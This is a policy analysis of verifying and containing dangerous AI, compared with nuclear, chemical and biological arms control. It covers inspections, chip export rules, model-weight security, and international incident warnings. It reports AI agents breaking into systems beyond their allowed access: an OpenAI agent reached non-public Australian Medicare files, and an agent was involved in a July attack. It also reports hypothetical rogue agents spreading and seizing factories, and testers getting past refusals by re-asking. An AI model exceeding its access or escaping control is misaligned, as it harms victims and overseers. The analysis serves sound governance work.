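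In November 2026, the agency said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of its declared material. It did not know the exact location of the Isfahan plant, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. Seventeen months had passed since the bombing began, and the agency's goal is to detect diversion within one month. If inspectors return, Kelly reports, their first task will be to check whether the seals are intact and whether any material is missing.

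Safeguards served their main purpose of alerting other governments that something was wrong, but they did not reveal where the uranium was. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which runs the safeguards, also closed a long-running case in Syria after the fall of the Assad government. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, credited the new authorities' openness, according to Dünya's *UAEA'dan İran uyarısı*. How much inspectors can establish depends heavily on whether the host government cooperates.

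Iran also told the agency that talks on inspections could not resume while the US president was threatening its nuclear facilities. Fear of attack could also discourage governments from declaring all their data centres, because a rival could use the list to choose targets. India and Pakistan have partly addressed this problem for nuclear sites. They agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they exchange lists of them every January.

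### Chemical plants and commercial secrets

Chemical weapons inspectors monitor an industry that resembles AI more closely. Private companies run most of the plants, and many of their products have both peaceful and military uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, goes into inks and can also be turned into mustard gas.

The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997 and has 193 members. It defines a chemical weapon mainly by purpose, so any toxic chemical counts unless it is intended for a permitted use and held in an amount that fits that use. Inspectors cannot see intentions, so the convention also lists particular chemicals in three schedules and sets amounts above which a company's plant must be declared or opened to inspection. Inspectors can use these lists to decide where to go, while the general definition covers weapons that nobody has thought of yet. An AI treaty could similarly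 combine a broad ban with compute limits.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out about 240 routine industry inspections in a normal year. Plants that handle Schedule 2 chemicals, which are dangerous but have some commercial uses, get at least 48 hours' notice, and inspections last up to four days. Most other commercial plants get five days' notice and a one-day visit. Inspectors check records and equipment against the plant's declaration, and may take samples to look for undeclared chemicals.

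Companies accepted this partly because governments consulted them early and ran trial inspections at real plants before finishing the treaty. AI negotiators could do the same at a working data centre.

The convention also lets any member request a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the host has no right to refuse. The OPCW's governing council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote within 12 hours to call the request frivolous or abusive. The host has up to 108 hours after the team reaches the country to let it inside the suspected site.

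To protect unrelated secrets, the host can use managed access. It may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers, limit what inspectors test for in a sample, or let inspectors choose a few rooms at random instead of seeing them all. Logging off computers is a reasonable concession at a chemical plant, where the evidence is in the pipes and tanks, but at a data centre the evidence is on the computers, and an operator could erase a great deal of it in 108 hours. Inspectors there would first need a way to preserve records, such as the regular hashes of model weights that Shavit proposes, and then a way to examine them without reading their contents.

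No state is publicly known to have requested a challenge inspection. Britain did not request one even after it blamed Russia for the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury. A state that requests an inspection may have to reveal its intelligence, and it will be embarrassed if inspectors find nothing. The accused state might also retaliate with its own request. The threat of an inspection could have deterred some violations, but there is no way to know how many. The longer a procedure goes unused, the harder it becomes to use for the first time. An AI treaty might work better with a fixed number of short-notice visits each year, chosen partly at random, so that a visit would not amount to an accusation.

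Routine checks also gave an incomplete picture of Syria's chemical weapons. Syria joined the convention in 2013, and international teams removed or destroyed about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals. But the OPCW kept finding gaps in the declaration, and its investigators later concluded that Syrian forces had used chemical weapons again. The destruction of declared stocks has gone much better. By July 2023 the OPCW had verified that members had destroyed all of them, more than 72,000 tonnes, including those of the United States and Russia.

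### Why biological weapons have no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but has no system for checking compliance. Members are supposed to exchange information about their laboratories each year, and many do not.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its secret weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people, partly under the cover of a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Western governments learned most about it from scientists who defected, beginning with Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

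States spent more than six years negotiating a protocol to add verification to the Biological Weapons Convention. The chairman's draft of 2001 would have required declarations from biodefence programmes, high-security laboratories and some commercial plants. It also provided for visits to randomly selected facilities and investigations of suspected violations.

The United States rejected the draft verification protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention in July 2001. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued that the protocol would not give much confidence that a state was complying, and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. A state can grow a small amount of a pathogen into a large one, and can clean a vaccine plant before inspectors arrive. American drug companies feared for their trade secrets. That December, the United States proposed ending the negotiating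 group's mandate, and the review conference adjourned without an agreement.

Another obstacle was that Iran, China and several other states wanted the protocol to loosen controls on biological exports, and Western governments refused. Many European governments were willing to accept the chairman's text despite its weaknesses because they thought some transparency was better than none. The American decision ended the talks, though the remaining disputes might have prevented agreement anyway. In 2022 the convention's members set up a working group to consider verification again.

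The American objection also has some force for AI. A government with a technological lead may see inspections as a bad bargain if they expose the secrets of honest companies but cannot find a small hidden project. Negotiators would need to get the confidential methods of checking data centres working before they asked governments to sign, or limit the first treaty to sites and runs too large to hide. Finished models are also more like pathogens than plutonium, because one stolen copy is enough to make more.

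### Which nuclear tools carry over

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines, one at a time, whether 24 of the IAEA's tools have counterparts for AI models or compute. It rates the tools by technical difficulty, the institutions they need, political support and the time they would take. The paper takes no position on whether to create an "IAEA for AI", an idea commentators often reject by comparing the institutions as a whole.

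The IAEA draws on states' reports, its own inspectors' findings, and other information such as news and satellite images. Analysts compare these sources, so a state that wants to hide something has to keep its story consistent across all of them. Krawec considers this overlap the main reason the system works and recommends a similar overlap for AI.

The IAEA's database of public information is the easiest inspection tool to copy for AI. Twice a day, software searches for news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts about nuclear technology, and labels each item by country, facility and stage of the fuel cycle. Analysts each spend between five minutes and an hour a day confirming or correcting the labels. A version for AI could track model releases, patents, chip shipments and research partnerships. Krawec rates it highly feasible because independent researchers could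 build it without permission, and Epoch AI's public records of data centres and chips already cover some of this information.

Voluntary reporting comes next, with a medium rating. Some states send the IAEA information they don't have to, such as records of trade in uranium ore concentrate, or report monthly instead of yearly. AI developers already publish system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. They could add incident reports, safety test results and summaries of the compute they used. Krawec thinks the threat of legislation might persuade them to do so.

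The third tool is the itemised list of all nuclear material at a site. The AI equivalent would be a confidential inventory of the chips, servers, memory, network equipment and cooling systems in each data centre. Krawec rates this inventory low for now because no international body has the power to demand one.

These ratings measure how easily a tool could be introduced, and the easiest tools to introduce would generally be the least effective against a determined cheat. A government hiding a data centre would not announce it or volunteer a report, but would find it much harder to evade an inventory that inspectors could check against the racks. The table adds other safeguards tools to Krawec's three, using what is known about inspecting data centres.

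| Nuclear tool | Closest equivalent for AI | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Database of public information | Records of models, data centres and chip sales | Well. Krawec: high feasibility |
| Voluntary reports | Fuller system cards and incident reports | Well, if developers agree. Krawec: medium |
| Itemised inventory | Confidential list of chips and equipment | Well, once a body can require it. Krawec: low |
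| Satellite images | The same | Well for large sites, poorly for small ones |
| Seals and cameras | Tamper-evident enclosures, cameras on racks | Partly. They show that a chip stayed in place, but not what it did |
| Material balance | Accounts of how chips spent their time | Needs a substitute, because work leaves the stock of chips unchanged |
| Measurement of material | Reruns of recorded work, power sensors | Needs a substitute, which researchers are still developing |
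| Environmental swabs | None | Does not carry over |

Chips are easier to count than plutonium because they have serial numbers and leave no residue in pipes, so an inventory should balance exactly. But nuclear accounting works because a bomb-maker has to take material away or produce more of it. A chip can do forbidden work without leaving its rack. Inspectors therefore need to account for chip-hours as well as chips, and records of chip-hours are much easier to falsify.

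AI inspectors would also have no equivalent of environmental sampling, which may matter just as much. Uranium particles can show that a building was used for nuclear work even after its owner has removed the machines. A training run leaves no comparable residue, and an owner can erase the logs and destroy the drives. Inspectors would have to record evidence during training or obtain the finished model.

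### The case against an "IAEA for AI"

Vadim Kozyulin of the Diplomatic Academy in Moscow considers an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency unlikely. In Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026), he says that verifying a comprehensive ban would be practically impossible because of secret research, the large number of users, the overlap between civil and military applications, and the speed at which the technology spreads into other systems.

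These problems are worse for AI because models can be copied. Eight kilograms of diverted plutonium is enough for about one bomb, and a second bomb needs as much again, but a stolen AI model can be copied many times. Nuclear material is also better evidence of intent than AI chips are. Iran's uranium enriched to 60 per cent has no convincing civilian purpose, while a stock of 10,000 AI chips might be used to design drugs, answer customers' questions or train a model for an army.

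Another objection is that compute limits have no fixed physical basis. Physics determines how much plutonium a bomb needs, and that amount does not change from year to year. The compute needed to train a model to a given capability is estimated to fall by a factor of three each year. If the significant quantity of plutonium shrank at that rate, 8 kg would become about 100 grams in four years, and inspectors would have to redesign the system.

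Nuclear and chemical inspections already cover private companies, so they are relevant to AI even though companies lead its development and governments built the first nuclear programmes. OPCW inspectors enter private chemical plants several times a week, and the IAEA inspects nuclear plants whether a company or a ministry owns them. In both cases the state signs the treaty and requires its companies to comply. A government may find it harder to control a company on which its army or economy depends, but it still has legal authority over the data centres on its territory.

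A bigger difference is that an AI agency would have to inspect the countries that nuclear safeguards largely leave out. The United States and China, which lead in AI, are two of the five recognised nuclear powers. These five accept IAEA safeguards voluntarily and choose which civilian facilities to offer, and their weapons programmes are outside the system. Great powers did accept the same rules as everyone else under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but by then most armies saw little use for chemical weapons. They see much more military value in AI.

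### Chips in place of plutonium

Defenders of the comparison reply that inspectors should treat chips as AI's equivalent of fissile material. Training the most capable models takes many thousands of chips. The ability to make advanced AI chips is less widespread than uranium ore, so chips are easier to control in this respect.

As nuclear safeguards do for nuclear material, a treaty could define a significant quantity of chips, meaning the number that could break its compute limit within a certain time, and use that time to set how quickly inspectors must detect a diversion. Under the strictest proposed ban, 10,000 diverted H100s could break the limit in about three days, so inspectors would have to detect the diversion faster than they would for plutonium metal. With a limit of 10^27 FLOP, 100,000 diverted chips would need about 290 days, which is within the range for low-enriched uranium,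 so visits every few months would be enough.

This works best for large training runs, where it answers most of the critics' objections by giving inspectors something scarce and countable to look for, even if the exact limit is partly arbitrary. The IAEA also adopted its figures as working assumptions for planning inspections, and the Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kg of plutonium.

The reply becomes weaker as the limit falls, because a group of chips too small for inspectors to find could then break the limit. Regularly lowering the limit would keep adding smaller sites that inspectors had not been watching.

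Controlling chips is much less effective once a dangerous model exists. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, so a thief could run a stolen model on a number of chips that no inspector would consider significant. Limits on chips could not recover the stolen file, but they could still restrict how many copies run at once.

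## Keeping dangerous models from spreading

A dangerous capability can reach another country in six ways. Somebody can steal the model's weights, or the developer can publish them. A foreign customer can rent the model, or rent chips to train another one. A rival can train its own model to imitate the original's answers, or build an equivalent independently. States have some ways to slow each of these, but they can do little to reverse the spread once it has happened.

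### Theft, and how well laboratories guard against it

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte, which fits on a drive smaller than a phone. A thief with a connection of one gigabit per second could copy it in a little over two hours. If the laboratory let no more than one megabyte per second leave the computers that hold the weights, copying them would take more than 11 days, giving staff a chance to notice. Developers can do little once weights have leaked. In March 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing its LLaMA model with approved researchers, somebody posted the weights on a public forum, and Meta's takedown requests did not stop copies from spreading.

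In *Securing AI Model Weights*, Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, proposed the most widely used scale for this kind of security. It has five levels, each defined by the kind of attacker a laboratory should be able to withstand.

| Security level | Attacker it should stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
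| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 experts, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The same agencies' highest-priority operations | 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion |

The lower levels mostly require good office security. To reach the higher levels, a laboratory has to move every copy of the weights onto a few closely monitored systems, cut the number of people with access to the weights, watch for disloyal staff and hire outsiders to attempt a theft. At the top level, SL5, it also has to isolate the weights almost completely from outside networks. The RAND team judged that no company could reach SL5 without help from national security agencies.

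A treaty could set a minimum security level for each capability threshold, for example SL3 for models that can help with serious cyberattacks and SL4 for anything more dangerous. Laboratories would have to keep a complete list of copies, which is difficult. OpenAI took six days after its lockdown in July to find one saved version that was still running. Governments would have to vet staff, warn companies about attackers and send in testers. All laboratories need to meet the same standard because a thief can choose the weakest target. If five laboratories hold equivalent models and each has a 10 per cent chance of having its weights stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft is 41 per cent.

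A shared standard is difficult because the attackers in the last two rows work for some of the states that would sign it. If the United States and China both signed, each would have to help the other's companies resist its own spies. Both would still have some reason to do this, since both would lose if a criminal group got hold of a dangerous model. Starting in the 1990s, the United States paid for fences, sensors and accounting systems at Russian nuclear sites for much the same reason.

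### Open release

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up monitoring, filters and the power to ban users. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the result, for models with dangerous abilities, as "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can often remove the refusals with further training. That training may not be necessary. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by asking again.

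Open models are also cheap to misuse. AISI ran long simulated attacks on a company network, which cost about $85 each with Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 4.5. With open models, each attack cost an estimated $46 using GLM-5.2, which got about as far as Opus 4.5, and $1.19 using V4-Pro, which did not get as far.

Cooperating states could require tests before publication and delay the release of a model that failed until software makers had fixed the flaws it could exploit. A blanket ban on open models would make it harder for hospitals and banks to keep data on their own machines, and would hinder some safety research that needs access to weights. After publication, states could order websites to remove a model, but this would mainly stop casual users. Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that US policymakers have discussed restricting Chinese open-weight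 models. American companies would probably comply with such restrictions, but they would not stop a hacker who had already downloaded a model.

### Rented access, imitation and rediscovery

Rented access to a hosted model is the easiest route to close, because the weights stay with the provider, which can refuse a request or cut off a customer. A customer who rents chips, however, can train a model on them and download the weights, and ending the lease won't recover those weights. States therefore have to check customers before training starts. Singh cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027.

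Even if a hosted model is well guarded, a rival can copy some of its abilities through distillation. The rival sends the model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to reproduce the answers, without ever seeing the weights. Providers can look for customers who do this, and states could help them share what they find, but nobody can make the rival delete the answers it has already collected.

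Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, copies only the abilities that appear in those outputs. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the US science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of building Kimi K3 partly from the outputs of Anthropic's Fable model. British and American government testers then found that Kimi K3 was much weaker at hacking than its general ability suggested. In a test based on 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, it scored 32 per cent, compared with 76 per cent for the leading US models. The US models gained full control of the target in 20 of the 41 cases, while Kimi K3 never did.

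The Decoder suggests that Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so the copied answers would have contained little about hacking. If so, output filters protect against imitation as well as misuse. But the accusation of copying is unproven, and Moonshot may have put less effort into training its model to hack. Kimi K3 still completed a 32-step simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, and it never refused to take part.

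States can do the least about independent rediscovery, in which a rival works out for itself how to build a dangerous model. The rival needs skilled people, compute and the knowledge that such a model is possible, which the first developer reveals by announcing its own. No agreement could make people forget a method, but limits on training compute would slow the rival down. Limits on research might too, though they would intrude much more on privacy.

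### How long containment could last

The time open models take to catch up is a rough measure of all these routes together. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the last date when no model was clearly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months. The average rises to six months if the open model must have the higher estimated score, not just one too close to call. From January 2023 to October 2025, the average was three months.

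For hacking alone, AISI estimated the gap at four to seven months for models released by June 2026, down from six to ten for most of 2025. Both estimates may be too low for the abilities that matter most, because open models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are secret, and leading companies do not release everything they build. The OpenAI research model behind most of the July attack, for instance, would not appear in any such comparison. Kimi K3's results also suggest that the latest jump in hacking ability is taking longer to copy.

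An open model might match a closed model's dangerous ability four months after it appears. If officials took a month to test the closed model and two more to agree on a response, their restriction would work for only one month. The reform of nuclear inspections after Iraq took six years, 18 times as long as this four-month gap. With so little time, containment would do little more than let people repair software and warn likely victims.

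States could lengthen the gap, because it reflects a world in which almost nobody is trying to maintain it. If they prevented theft and persuaded developers to withhold dangerous weights, the remaining limit would be how fast training gets cheaper. Let R be the compute that the first developer used, divided by the most that anyone else can obtain or is allowed to use. If the compute needed falls by a factor of g each year, the others catch up after

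years = ln(R) / ln(g)

| First developer's advantage in compute (R) | Compute needed halves yearly | Falls threefold | Falls fivefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.3 years | 2.1 years | 1.4 years |
| 100 times | 6.6 years | 4.2 years | 2.9 years |
| 1,000 times | 10 years | 6.3 years | 4.3 years |

These figures are probably optimistic for any model that the public can use. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, took 6.6 x 10^25 FLOP to train, though it labels the figure speculative. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model released less than six months later, took about 5.8 x 10^24 FLOP and scored almost as well on Epoch AI's index, 148 against 150. That is an 11-fold reduction in compute. At the threefold rate, the reduction over that period would have been less than twofold. Part of the difference may come from training aimed at public tests, and part from imitation,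 since a distilled model benefits from compute that another developer used.

A ban starting at 10^25 FLOP would have allowed Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7, all strong open models when they appeared. Each took between 4 and 6 x 10^24 FLOP to train.

### The controls in force in late 2026

Governments already limit the spread of AI, mainly by restricting chip sales. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security said its restrictions on sales to China, which began in 2022, targeted chips "critical for military advantage". By November 2026 the best chip China could buy under licence was Nvidia's H200, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said few orders had come in, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

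Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) explains that the older rules already required licences to ship advanced chips to about 40 countries, and to Chinese-owned companies anywhere. A Chinese company could still rent the same chips from somebody else's data centre in Malaysia. BIS issued a rule against this on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives companies based in China or other restricted countries more than a set amount of computing power.

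The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this at about 750 H100s. At 40 per cent of their rated speed, that many chips would take more than a century to reach 10^27 FLOP but 39 days to reach 10^24. The rule therefore hinders the largest training runs but still allows one large enough to break the strictest proposed ban.

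A safety treaty could use the rule's checks to find out who is training large models, whatever their nationality. Under the rule, an exporter must find out who the data centre's customers are and who owns them. If the data centre will not disclose this, the law presumes that the exporter knew about the forbidden use, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that chips already installed abroad can need a new authorisation if their owner starts renting them to restricted customers.

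Shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need licences too, because BIS considers smuggling more likely there. The Business Times' *US to curb Chinese access to AI chips* notes that American companies' data centres in those countries are exempt.

The same November rule formally removed an export control on advanced model weights. A January 2025 regulation had added the control, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, but the new administration announced that May that it would not enforce it. American policy now puts more effort into the chips used to produce a dangerous model than into the model's weights, which a thief could steal.

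Ten governments also signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November. They belong to Pax Silica, a group that the US State Department launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, minerals and energy for AI. The signatories are the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The text, given in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), commits them to work together to protect sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure, and to set up working groups. It does not list controlled goods or provide for inspections. Taiwan and the Netherlands, where TSMC and ASML are based, did not sign.

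Neither measure has safety, in the sense of preventing loss of control, as a stated purpose. The November rule, as quoted by Holland & Knight, is meant to stop foreign actors from using American technology to "threaten U.S. national security and foreign policy interests". The declaration is about economic security. It mentions risks from the "misuse" of sensitive technologies, and one proposed working group would cover AI security and resilience, so members could take up safety there. The text does not limit what members may build or publish themselves. Bessent came closest to a safety argument when he said that an American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

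### What earlier supplier groups achieved

Countries that sell dangerous technology have coordinated their controls before. India tested a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, and the main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The group now has 48 members, which agree by consensus on which goods to control and the conditions of sale. Each government then issues or refuses its own export licences.

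The group had only partial success against Pakistan's nuclear weapons program. In 1978, under heavy American pressure and just after the group published its first guidelines, France abandoned the sale of a plant that would have let Pakistan extract plutonium. Pakistan enriched uranium instead. The engineer A. Q. Khan had taken centrifuge designs from the Netherlands, and his buyers got ordinary-looking parts from European companies. Many of these parts were not yet on any control list. An AI regime that controlled chips but neglected model weights would have a similar weakness, because weights can be stolen as the centrifuge designs were.

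The Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, covers conventional weapons and goods with both civil and military uses. Its 42 members keep common lists of controlled items and tell one another about certain sales and refusals. One success was its strict rules for exporting shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles, which members tightened in 2003. Other international bodies later adopted similar rules. But every member must agree to additions to the lists, and Russia has blocked many proposals since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Several governments have introduced matching controls on quantum computers and chipmaking tools outside the arrangement. AI lists would need updating far more often than missile lists, so requiring unanimity would be a serious handicap.

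States can also intercept goods in transit. The Proliferation Security Initiative, which the United States launched in 2003, has no treaty or secretariat. More than 100 states have endorsed its principles, under which they search suspicious ships in their own ports, or at sea with the consent of the country whose flag the ship flies. In October 2003, American and British intelligence led to the diversion of the *BBC China*, a German-owned ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, and Libya gave up its weapons programme two months later. Officials still disagree about how much credit the initiative deserves. Its partners did not stop North Korea from helping Syria build a secret reactor, which Israel bombed in 2007.

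Interdiction would suit AI chips, which travel in heavy servers through ports and airports, although smugglers have already moved hundreds of thousands of them past export controls. It would do almost nothing to stop the spread of model weights, which a thief can send over a network.

### Whether such clubs only protect the leaders

Countries outside these groups have long suspected that the groups exist to protect their members' advantage. The Nuclear Suppliers Group began with secret meetings in London, and developing countries complained that it was a cartel denying them technology that the Non-Proliferation Treaty had promised. In 2008 its members made an exception for India, which had never joined the treaty and was a promising customer for nuclear exports.

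China raises the same objection about AI. When asked about the San Francisco Declaration, the foreign ministry's Mao Ning said that countries should not form "exclusive groupings", according to Tseng's *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (2026). A day later her colleague Guo Jiakun called the chip rule economic coercion. The US Commerce Department says the rule only stops companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries, according to The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026).

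Even members have some reason to complain. Singapore signed the declaration on 15 November, and the next day the United States began requiring licences to ship advanced chips there. The United Arab Emirates also signed and now faces a similar requirement, with exceptions for approved companies. Chip designers based in Israel, another signatory, cannot qualify for the "authorized" status available to companies from many other allied countries.

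Defenders of supplier groups reply that an unequal restriction can still make everyone safer. A nuclear bomb in one more country would have endangered that country's neighbours first, and a model that can break into hospital computers is a threat wherever it runs. Slowing the spread of such models also gives countries without AI companies time to repair their systems. Countries outside the supplier groups have sometimes come to agree. Argentina, Brazil and South Africa all gave up nuclear weapons work and joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in the 1990s, and China joined in 2004.

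That reply would be convincing if the group's members accepted limits on their own most dangerous models and shared the benefits of the safe ones. It is a weak defense of the controls of late 2026, which restrict who may buy or rent chips but don't limit what the leading developers train. No export control would have prevented the July attack, which came from an American company that had all the chips it needed.

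## Warning other countries when something goes wrong

Controls on chips and weights cannot prevent every accident, so states also need a way to warn one another when an AI agent gets into computer systems abroad. The developer usually has the records that explain what happened, but the victim may be a foreign ministry or hospital that has never dealt with the developer. Someone has to pass the warning to the victim quickly and convince its government that nobody ordered an attack.

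### What a warning system needs

A warning usually has to start with the AI company, because governments do not see its logs. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA, a US government broadcaster, that the United States and China would each need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on what kind of event obliges one to tell the other.

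Specialists expect different kinds of incident to trigger a warning. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A government would hear about intrusions while they were still minor under Triolo's trigger, but it might receive so many alerts that officials stopped reading them. Chan's would let companies keep quiet about most intrusions, including some that later get worse. A treaty could use both levels, with technical staff handling minor cases and ministers handling serious ones. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, says both countries' leaders should hear quickly about an incident that affects nuclear command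 systems.

The system also needs a deadline for sending warnings, with a defined starting point. Counting from when an agent breaks in could make a warning due much earlier than counting from when the developer notices. To receive warnings, each government needs a contact point staffed at all hours by people who can understand a technical message and have the authority to act on it. Triolo suggests dedicated technical staff, perhaps at the existing AI safety institutes.

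Both sides should agree in advance on what a warning will contain. A useful first alert would give the time of the intrusion, the systems the agent reached, the network addresses and accounts it used, whether it is still active and what the developer has done to stop it. The victim could then search its own networks, and the developer wouldn't have to reveal its model weights or training methods. Warnings are harder to handle when the agent got in through an unknown software flaw. The victim needs a description of the flaw to repair it, but a rival government could use the same description to break into other computers. One solution is to tell the software's maker first and send the details abroad once a repair is ready, though the victim would remain vulnerable until then.

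### The Medicare breach

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent reached non-public files on the Australian government's portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the event.

At least 44 of those days passed before OpenAI knew anything. Another 10 to 40 passed between discovery and warning, depending on when in August the company found out. A better warning system could have shortened only the time after discovery.

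OpenAI had no duty at the time to tell Australia by a set date. No treaty defined which intrusions it had to report abroad or how soon, so the company decided for itself. The lack of an agreed contact point seems to have mattered less, since OpenAI did reach the Australian government. Australia had little reason to suspect a deliberate attack, because the company that owned the agent was from an allied country and had come forward itself.

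The length of the deadline matters. If OpenAI had been required to warn Australia within 24 hours of discovery, Australia would have known by 1 September at the latest. A 15-day limit might have changed nothing, because if OpenAI found out on or after 26 August, it could have waited until 10 September and still complied.

To shorten the first 44 days, rules would have to oblige developers to look for intrusions as well as report them. On 21 July, OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, but it did not learn of the Australian intrusion until August. The rules could require developers to record every outside system their agents contact, and to search those records for other victims as soon as they discover one escape.

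### Reporting duties in Europe and California

The EU's AI Act already requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI signed in 2025, adds deadlines that run from when a company learns that its model was involved. Companies have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

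California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Large developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. The law counts a loss of control as an incident only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring is covered only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

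These rules may not cover the Medicare breach. It caused no known injury, so California's loss-of-control category would not apply. It looks more like the cybersecurity breaches in the European code, but officials could dispute whether it was serious enough, and the AI Act may not cover a model that a company uses only internally. Any report would have gone to officials in Brussels or Sacramento, and neither law requires them to tell Australia.

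Both laws do allow information to reach other governments. Under the AI Act, the Commission can exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed a suitable confidentiality agreement. California's officials may pass reports to the US government, which could forward them, but the law does not list foreign governments among the permitted recipients. Chinese rules in force since November 2025 are faster, requiring network operators to report the more serious cybersecurity incidents within one to four hours. But they are aimed mainly at organisations whose own systems are affected, so they would be a poor way to learn that a Chinese developer's agent had broken into a computer elsewhere.

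Governments could use these laws to warn each other if they added one requirement. A company that found its agent had entered a foreign system would send its own government a brief alert within 24 hours, and that government would forward it to the affected country within another 24. The full report could follow on the domestic timetable and go only to the company's own government. Under this rule, Australia would have been warned within two days of OpenAI's discovery.

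A duty to report incidents may make companies look less hard for them. American aviation regulators have dealt with a similar problem since the 1970s by waiving some penalties for pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes. AI regulators could do the same for companies that report early, while punishing those that fail to keep or search their records.

### Telling an accident from an attack

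A prompt warning is of limited use if the recipient doesn't believe it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise that tested how American officials might respond to a major cyberattack without knowing who was behind it. The team ran the scenario, "Robot Insurgency", four times over two months starting in spring 2025. Participants spent two hours playing members of the Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the US president on national security.

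In the first half, a cyberattack had hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries reported similar attacks. In the second half, set a week later, participants learned that AI agents had carried out the attack by themselves. The agents were spreading through computers worldwide and had begun taking over factories, and nobody knew their goals.

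The four sessions had 50 places. Current or former US officials filled 17 of them, including seven who had served at the most senior level, and analysts from RAND and other organisations filled the other 33.

Participants' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted a forceful response that would also deter Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, participants wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI agent was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. They saw these responses as incompatible, because the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation.

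Some measures made sense whoever was to blame, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attack might have compromised. Participants also wanted better ways to find out who owned an agent and whether an attack was accidental. In all four sessions, they said a back channel to China on rogue agents would be useful, and the two governments should set it up before a crisis. One group added that the channel would need its own equipment, because a rogue agent might already have compromised ordinary telecommunications.

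The exercise is fairly good evidence that American officials would want to identify the culprit before acting. It is much weaker evidence about whether a warning would work, because nobody played the Chinese government. Participants also received a definite answer after a week, which real investigators may be unable to provide.

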